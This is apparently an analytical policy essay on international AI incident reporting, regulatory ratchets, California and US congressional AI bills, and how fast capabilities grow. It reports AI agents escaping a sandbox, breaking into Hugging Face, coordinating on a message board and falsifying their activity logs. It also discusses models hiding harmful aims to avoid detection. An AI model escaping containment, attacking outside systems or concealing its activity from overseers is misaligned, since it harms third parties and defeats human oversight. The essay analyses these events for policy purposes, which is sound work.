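A notice can reveal what a model can do. If Washington had told Beijing about the Hugging Face attack in July, it would have disclosed that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could combine several unknown flaws to escape a sandbox. That disclosure would have done little harm, because OpenAI announced the attack itself within days. Disclosing an incident inside a classified project, or one that nobody outside had noticed, would do much more harm.

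Governments also fear being punished for reporting honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. An AI treaty could state that a notice is not an admission of fault, as the European Commission already does for companies' reports. It could also forbid countries from using a notice to justify trade restrictions. That ban would be hard to get from the United States and China, whose disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

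#### The chance of discovery

Radiation monitors revealed both Chernobyl and the 2017 ruthenium release when no government had reported them. For a large nuclear accident, $q$ is close to 1. AI has no comparable monitors, and in 2026 some victims did not notice they had been attacked or could not tell whose agents had attacked them.

Developers can see most kinds of incident early but have the least reason to report them, which Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". Outsiders do find some incidents, and Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence services and journalists uncovered state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. But neither a government nor a treaty's members could count on finding an accident that stayed inside a foreign laboratory. Requiring agents to carry some identification would raise $q$ for accidents that reach other people's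 computers, though not for downloaded models whose users can remove the identification.

#### Accidents that look like attacks

The best reason to expect some reporting is that both governments would lose if one mistook an accident for an attack. Suppose an American agent escapes from a hacking test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The defenders see a fast, skilled intrusion from American servers. Without a warning, they could reasonably conclude that the American military was responsible, and China might retaliate. For an accident like this, $B$ is very large, so Washington would probably warn Beijing even if nobody could otherwise trace the agent.

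Beijing might still doubt the call, because a government that had launched a real attack could also claim it was an accident. The notice would be more convincing if it included information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as every address and stolen password the agent was using. Shutting the agent down while Beijing watched would also help.

Governments are therefore likely to report conspicuous accidents abroad and keep quiet about small ones at home. This is unfortunate because small accidents are often precursors to serious ones. OpenAI's observations in late May would have been very useful to developers in other countries, but $B$ was low for the US government and $q$ was probably close to zero. National reporting rules and exchanges between engineers seem more likely than a treaty between rivals to reveal such cases.

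Giving governments a right to question each other could bring out some of what they don't volunteer. The victim of an AI intrusion often notices it before the developer does, so a government should be able to ask another whether an agent is one of its own and get an answer within a fixed time. The World Health Organization can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. The answer may be false, as Moscow's was when Sweden asked about Chernobyl, but being caught would do a government more harm if it had lied on the record.

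Using the channel before an emergency would also help. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The IAEA runs regular exercises for its network, the simplest of which checks whether national contact points answer. The two governments could run that check every month without revealing anything about their models.

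## Whether reporting would tighten regulation step by step

Warnings between governments don't limit what anybody builds. States have tended to accept binding limits on a dangerous technology only after a disaster, and an AI disaster large enough to make rivals agree on strong international control might be too large to recover from. Nobody could recall a stolen model, and an engineered pandemic would keep spreading while governments negotiated a treaty. Some people therefore hope that small incidents can lead to strong controls instead, if authorities hear of them in time and tighten the rules after each one.

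### What a ratchet would have to do

A regulatory ratchet is a process in which each incident tightens the rules and the rules do not loosen again in between. Suppose we could measure how strict the rules are on one matter, such as which events a developer has to report. Let $r_{n-1}$ be the strictness just before incident $n$, $s_n$ the strictness after the authorities have responded to it, and $r_n$ the strictness just before the next incident. A ratchet requires, for every $n$:

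$$r_{n-1} < s_n \le r_n$$

The first inequality means that the incident led to tighter rules, and the second means that nobody relaxed them afterwards. A single reform after a crisis needs to satisfy only the first, and only once. Even a large reform can later be undone. For example, the NRC approved an office for studying event reports after Three Mile Island and abolished it 20 years later.

It is fairer to read the definition as including only incidents that reveal a weakness the rules do not cover. Taken literally, it would rule out every industry, because regulators sensibly ignore most minor incidents.

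The hope that reporting would produce such a ratchet for AI depends on seven premises:

1. Precursors come before a catastrophe.
2. Somebody detects and reports them.
3. The authorities understand what they mean.
4. The authorities tighten the rules in response.
5. The tighter rules last.
6. The rules keep pace with what the models can do.
7. Different countries' rules converge.

If each of the seven premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the probability that all seven held would be $0.8^7$, or about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 48 per cent. The 80 and 90 per cent figures are invented. Reporting would still be useful if it tightened regulation only part of the way. For example, better containment rules in California would reduce the risk from Californian companies even if no other government copied them.

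### Whether there would be warnings

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise. The agents' use of the German wiki, for example, was a precursor to the attack on Hugging Face. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, so misuse seems to have precursors too.

How many warnings to expect depends on how often a given kind of incident turns into a catastrophe. If it does so with probability $p$ each time, the average number of harmless incidents before the first catastrophe is:

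$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in 100, there would be an average of 99 harmless incidents before the first catastrophe, and about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within the first ten incidents. If $p$ is one in four, regulators would get an average of three warnings. For AI, $p$ probably rises over time, because a more capable agent can do more damage after the same escape. A long record of harmless escapes by weaker models is therefore limited evidence that escapes by more capable ones will be harmless.

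Some catastrophes might come without warning, because a model that had learned to hide a harmful aim until it could succeed would cause no near misses. One reply is that weaker models with the same tendency would probably try too early and get caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their activity logs but also left transcripts of their reasoning that investigators could read.

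This reply is fairly convincing for the next few models but less so for later ones. Developers train models not to repeat the misbehaviour they catch, but this leaves undetected misbehaviour uncorrected. After several rounds of such training, a fall in reported incidents could mean that models have become either safer or better at avoiding detection.

Warnings can also come too late for legislators to tighten the rules before the next incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of setting up their message board. A prompt report might have helped someone stop the attack, but no legislature could have changed the rules in that time.

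Rules for sudden failures have to be based on evidence other than past incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers use modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill.

### Whether authorities would learn enough

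Detection and reporting both went badly in 2026. A near-miss threshold would help with reporting, but better detection needs a duty to monitor.

Outsiders also find it hard to interpret what they are shown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material.

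A regulator with the power to demand documents could use such evidence even if the public never saw it. But access alone would not have been enough here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Faster research also isn't an incident, so a system that collected only incident reports would not have revealed it.

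Authorities can sometimes act without a full explanation. If an agent escapes through a software service, requiring a second barrier around that service is sensible even if researchers disagree about why the agent tried to escape. The third premise is therefore easier to satisfy for containment than for questions about why a model acted as it did or how fast AI is improving.

### California from 2024 to 2026

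California offers the best test of whether incidents lead to tighter rules, because the same governor considered many of the same proposals before and after the incidents.

In 2024 California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, according to the legislature's summary, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls it unusual that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

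The expert report he then commissioned appeared in June 2025 and recommended both a system for reporting harmful events and thresholds that governments could revise as the technology changed. The following month, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 on the basis of the report. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the new bill narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch", since it required developers to describe their safety practices but set no particular standards. According to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, industry lobbying weakened it further. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

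| Date | Step | What changed for developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Nothing |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and a narrow duty to report, from January 2026 |
| August 2026 | Cal OES says the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold | Nothing |
| Early September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | A certification scheme for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors |
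| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs his executive order | Nothing directly; state agencies receive deadlines |
| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes its recommendations | Nothing until the legislature acts |

The September order directed state agencies to study four changes to the law. Under the first three, independent verifiers would work inside the largest developers' laboratories, check the safety documents that companies already file, and regularly test a "kill switch" for frontier models. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported. The wider definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, which the current one leaves out.

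The recommendations went further than the order's list. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

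The incidents clearly influenced this sequence. The order cites "revelations" that agents had hacked other companies, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. But she also describes the panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Several industry leaders had also just endorsed a slowdown. It's impossible to say how much effect the incidents would have had on their own.

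The incidents also produced few new ideas. Audits and shutdown powers were in SB 1047, and the two bills Newsom signed in early September dated from 2025. The incidents made it politically easier to adopt ideas that campaigners had already worked out, much as Three Mile Island did for earlier proposals to analyse nuclear event reports.

California has not yet completed a step under the definition of a ratchet. SB 53 did tighten regulation, but no particular incident prompted it. The response to the summer's incidents so far is an order to state agencies and a set of recommendations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the attack. A special session, which Newsom suggested in September, or an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds majority, could be much faster.

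#### Legal reports or publicity

No known report under SB 53 prompted any of these steps. The summer's incidents became public in other ways. Cal OES may have received confidential reports, but neither the order nor the governor's announcement mentions any. In Europe, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it also announced the attack publicly, so one can't separate the effects of the report from those of the announcement.

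On this evidence, publicity influences politicians more than legally required reports do. But publicity is unreliable, because companies that have now seen the political consequences of disclosure may keep quiet next time. A legal duty to report would be most valuable if companies stopped disclosing incidents voluntarily.

SB 53 may have contributed in a less obvious way, by showing legislators exactly which definition to change. Because the law existed, a state official had to explain to them why the attack did not count. Without a reporting law, the attack would still have been a scandal, but legislators would have had no obvious clause to amend.

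### The bills in Congress

Congress was considering incident reporting before the summer's incidents became public. A House bill on the subject was in the news in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, too soon for the attack to have inspired the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as setting uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

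Pressure for AI legislation grew in September, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pushing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

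*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards; independent organisations do the testing |
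| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representative Don Beyer | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

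The proposals have become much stronger since July, when the FRONTIER Act seemed designed to replace state rules with national ones. The incidents, the whistleblowers and a shift in what voters wanted probably helped. But none of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a bill, and he has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

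The White House has nevertheless acted faster than Congress. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, though a future White House could easily drop such a demand.

### Whether tighter rules would last

The EU loosened some of its AI rules during a run of incidents. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, it postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus. The rules for those systems therefore fail the test for a ratchet. But the delay isn't evidence that European governments ignored what frontier agents had done, because legislators had almost certainly settled the text before OpenAI's announcement. They also left the duties for frontier models in force, and enforcement of those duties grew stronger soon afterwards.

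Companies' own safeguards may be even less durable, because a company could relax them without a legislature's approval. OpenAI did act far sooner than any legislature. Within a month of the attack, it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had better security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the pause alongside OpenAI's complaints about the cost of such controls.

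#### Getting used to incidents

Frequent reports could make people less worried. If newspapers describe an escaped agent every week and nobody gets hurt, readers may reasonably conclude that escapes are harmless. The governor's office already speaks of "dozens" of recent incidents. As reports accumulate, a legislator may find it hard to get colleagues to attend a hearing.

There was little sign of habituation by December. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll, commissioned by their own publication, which found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. But five months is too short to rule habituation out, and the NRC dismantled its system for reading event reports during quiet periods that lasted years.

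A severity rating would help the public notice when incidents were getting worse. Legislators could also write the response into law in advance, so that it didn't depend on how people felt at the time. For example, if a developer's agents broke into outside systems twice within 12 months, the law could suspend similar tests until an independent inspector had approved the sandbox. But a developer would then have a strong reason to hide the second break-in, so the law would also need to require monitoring and punish concealment more heavily than the break-in itself.

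#### Reporting instead of stronger rules

Lawmakers can also pass a reporting law to avoid passing anything stronger. California's history gives this objection some support, since the state rejected a bill with audits and shutdown powers and then adopted one that relied mainly on transparency. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but SB 53 did not give Cal OES the power to order a developer to act on an incident.

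Singer and colleagues defend starting with transparency because acting too early can entrench bad rules and acting too late can leave society exposed, a problem they call an evidence dilemma. Later events partly support their argument, since Newsom was promoting state-set standards about 14 months after signing SB 53. But the evidence that changed his mind did not come through the law's reporting system.

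It isn't clear what California lost by waiting. An auditor under SB 1047 might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on its hacking tests, or might have checked only whether the company had followed its own written plan. A reporting law would be less likely to take the place of further rules if it also set a date by which legislators had to review the reports and vote on whether to add such rules.

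### Whether rules could keep pace

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If that rate continues for $T$ months and the doubling time is $d$ months, horizons grow by a factor of:

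$$G = 2^{T/d}$$

Over a 12-month rulemaking, horizons double about 3.3 times ($T/d = 12/3.6$) and grow roughly 10-fold. Over 18 months, they double five times and grow 32-fold. The last column of the table shows the result if progress were half as fast.

| Delay | Example | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 1.1 | 1.05 |
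| 2 months | Newsom's order to the recommendations | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | A one-year rulemaking | 10 | 3.2 |
| 14.4 months | Newsom's order to its last deadline, 1 December 2027 | 16 | 4 |
| 18 months | Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 32 | 5.7 |

The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. Tenfold growth would bring that to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, and 32-fold growth to 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. If legislators based a rule on today's incidents, it might first apply to models with very different abilities. The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline hardly matters by comparison, because most of the delay comes after the report.

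#### Why task length is only a proxy for danger

A 32-fold longer horizon does not make an agent 32 times as dangerous. The tasks come mostly from software work, so they are a poor measure of, for example, whether an agent could help make biological weapons. Danger also depends on what an agent tries to do and what it has access to. An agent filing a real visa application could do harm even though the task is short, while a much more capable agent in a secure sandbox may harm nobody. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for most important work but could be plenty for a hacker, who can keep trying until one attempt works.

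Critics also question what the horizons show about ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to treating a measure of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based projections, so the growth factors in the table may be too high for real work.

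Other evidence points towards rapid progress. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from three-fold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure also works out at about 10-fold a year, so growth had not slowed by then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

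#### Making the delay matter less

A ban on letting AI agents into other people's systems makes as much sense for a model with a 900-hour horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon, but a rule that specifies a particular sandbox could be useless within a year. Legislators can therefore set the required outcome in the statute and let a regulator update the technical requirements. This fits the 2025 California report's advice to include ways to revise thresholds.

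Emergency powers also help. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt to dangerous work almost immediately, although most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. A regulator would still need to know when to use such a power, so incident reports might be more useful for triggering emergency orders than for prompting new laws.

The other option is to slow the models' progress. The doubling time would have to rise from 3.6 months to 18 to keep growth to two-fold during an 18-month delay. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on capability growth, which could in principle achieve this. Such limits would burden developers far more than a reporting duty, especially if rivals abroad didn't face them.

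### Whether governments would move together

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which shows that American states can converge on a rule, though so far only a narrow one. If California widens the definition, New York might be able to do the same through rulemaking, while Illinois would probably need to amend its law. A developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest rule anyway, so one state can raise the standard for the others.

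States might instead compete for companies by offering weaker rules. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so the state has more to lose than any other if they leave, yet it is moving towards stricter rules. Leaving would not obviously help a company that still wanted to sell its models there, and engineers and investors are hard to relocate.

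Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle. Kuang describes Trump as determined to speed up AI development because of competition from China. A government in that position can accept rules that impose little burden, such as reporting and contact points, even if its rival does not follow. Containment is more burdensome, as OpenAI's complaints show, but it also protects the developer's own secrets. Caps on capabilities would give up part of a country's lead, so neither government is likely to adopt them alone. Of these measures, caps are also the closest to the strong international control that a disaster might force.

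Diplomacy in 2026 fit this pattern. Trump agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents but still opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is perhaps the best historical evidence that a near miss can lead to more. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Several arms control treaties followed over the next decades. But the leaders had personally faced the possibility of nuclear war, and a break-in at a software company is unlikely to frighten anyone as much. Some of the limits also ended when the United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.
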